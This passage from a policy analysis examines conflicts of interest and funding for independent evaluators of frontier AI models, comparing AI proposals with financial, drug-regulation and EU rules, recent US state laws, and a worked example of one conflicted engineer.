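None of these financial rules covers shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which warns of a "monoculture" because evaluators and company employees often know each other and think alike about AI's dangers. They say more research is needed on detecting political or ideological conflicts. Until a good method exists, a review body may do better to appoint people who disagree than to try to measure ideology.

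The AI proposals are mostly untested. The NeurIPS panel would start with a pilot of at most five papers in each round, and there seems to be no published comparison of reviews with and without AEF-1's rules. There are plausible reasons for a 24-month limit, but it isn't known whether it produces better judgements than a limit of 12 or 36 months.

### Who pays the reviewers

Even a reviewer with no shares and no past job at the company may want to be hired again. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present system, in which AI companies usually choose and pay their evaluators, to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating. AI companies have less reason to shop around because they don't yet need a passing grade to sell a model, but compulsory audits would give them more reason to do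 so.

Evaluators can refuse the companies' money, as METR does. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, also refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research. Donors usually pay instead, but they can have interests too. Bak-Coleman complains that under AEF-1 an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

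Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. The fund would also rotate assessors so that none worked with the same company for too long. Its weak points are that the companies' own body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start it, and that contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying.

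Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions to their fund compulsory, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Evaluators couldn't sell the company advice on fixing what they found. The fund would also set aside money to repeat contested tests.

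The proposal draws on the US body that oversees company auditors, which is funded by compulsory fees. Another model is the fees that drug companies have paid towards FDA reviews since 1992. These precedents show that an industry can pay for its own oversight without choosing the reviewer. The industry still has some influence, because Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years and the FDA negotiates the terms with the companies first. Four people, all affiliated with an evaluation foundation, wrote the AI proposal, so organisations like theirs could benefit from such a fund.

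A trust is another way to separate funding from control. Meta put $130 million into one to support its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still relies on the company for more. An AI evaluator with the same arrangement wouldn't lose its existing funding over one harsh report, but it might worry about future funding as the trust ran down.

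### Laws on audits and verification organisations

American lawmakers have started to require independence without saying much about what it means. Kalkar and colleagues give the position in October 2026:

| Law or bill | Status | What it does | Terms for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets organisations apply to the state for designation as an IVO | Must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
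| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers | Must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026; not law | Would require an assessment of very large developers every six months | Would need a licence through the Commerce Department |

California's law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. Its main effect may be to give buyers, insurers and courts a list of organisations that have passed a state check. Such a list would help a review body find candidates, but it wouldn't show whether a particular employee owned shares in the company under review.

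Illinois requires the audit, but the developer hires the auditor, so "financially independent" probably can't mean taking no money from the company. It could reasonably mean owning no shares in the company and receiving no income from it except the audit fee. A stricter reading would also limit the fee's share of the auditor's total income, which would rule out a small firm that earned most of its money from one AI company.

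Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot with up to five IVOs. Companies that pass their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them another reason to want a lenient assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if its independence were compromised, a useful power that an initial check can't replace.

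The European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, and published the workshop's report as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

In the voluntary White House accord, AI companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but NPR notes that there are no uniform rules for such work.

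### One expert under each rule

Suppose an engineer helped run biological safety tests at an AI company until 14 months ago, though she didn't lead the work. She now teaches at a university and takes no money from the company, but owns $400,000 of its shares. The shares aren't listed on a stock exchange, so she can't easily sell them. A review body wants her help with the company's tests of its newest model.

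| Rule | Role it would probably allow | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | Invited specialist | She has useful knowledge and a serious conflict |
| EMA | Expert witness | She owns shares and left less than three years ago |
| US federal committee | None, or full member with a waiver | The exemption for small holdings doesn't cover unlisted shares |
| National Academies | None, or full member with a disclosed conflict | It depends on whether they could find someone else |
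| EU scientific panel | Full member, perhaps kept off this task | It has no cooling-off period, and she has to declare the shares but not sell them |
| AEF-1 | None in this evaluation | She owns part of the company |
| NeurIPS proposal | Non-voting consultant at most | She owns shares and may fail the 24-month test |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Depends on the length of the cooling-off period | She recently moved from industry |

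The same person could therefore be a voting member under one rule and have no role under another. Her role on the NeurIPS panel depends largely on whether her old salary counts as "funding". She might not qualify even as a consultant, because the proposal reserves that role for industry researchers and she now works at a university. A narrow reading would let the panel consult a current employee of an AI company but not a former one, which can't be the intent.

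If she found a buyer for her shares, she would no longer need a waiver for them to serve on a federal committee, and US ethics rules treat a former employer as a special concern for only one year. AEF-1 would apparently let her take part at once. The NeurIPS panel would make her wait another ten months if her salary counted, and the EMA's three-year period would have 22 months left.

Her shares would also matter if she reviewed a rival's model, because a harsh finding could help her old company. AEF-1's rule covers shares in the company under evaluation, so it wouldn't clearly stop her. The US statute might, if the review would directly and predictably affect the value of her shares. After D & A Pharma, an EU body would be unwise to let her do the review.

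### Strict exclusion and managed participation

Supporters of strict exclusion can argue that conflicts are much harder to manage than they look, because a specialist without a vote can still influence the panel. She may be the only member who understands the test, so the others could adopt her view without realising how much they had relied on it.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the students didn't discount the advice enough. Scientists on a panel may behave differently, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

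Exclusion is also easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether a member owns shares, while a waiver depends on an official's opinion that she is irreplaceable. If officials grant waivers often enough, few people will be excluded. A firm ban would also give universities and governments a reason to train people without conflicts of interest, and would let a panel defend an unwelcome finding in court. The FDA evidence gives some support to a ban, since the advisers with the largest financial interests were no more expert than those with smaller ones.

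There is also a strong case for managed participation, first because a ban would remove conflicted experts' knowledge. When Congress in effect excluded conflicted members from FDA committees, average expertise fell sharply. AI panels would have fewer replacements to choose from than the FDA did, particularly people who know how to draw out a new model's abilities or keep its agents under control. A panel that excluded everyone with such experience would depend more on the company's explanation of its tests, which comes from people with much larger conflicts.

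A ban may also make ties harder to detect. An expert who can't join the panel can still speak to it as a guest or advise a member privately, often under weaker disclosure rules. Giving her a defined role lets the panel record what she said and ask someone else to check it. And if almost any tie is disqualifying, whoever appoints the members can find a reason to remove nearly anyone, as supporters of the dismissed vaccine committee might argue.

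Rules should be stricter about shares than about past jobs. Shares give the engineer a reason to favour the company but no useful knowledge, so a panel loses no expertise by requiring her to sell them if she can. Her old job gave her both her loyalty to the company and her expertise, and no rule can remove the loyalty while keeping the expertise.

Managed participation by a former employee of the company works best when the panel can check her answers. She can tell the panel which version of the model the company usually tests and where the records are, and someone else can check the records. Asking her whether her former colleagues tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities is much riskier because she would be judging her friends, although the panel might need her experience to answer that question.
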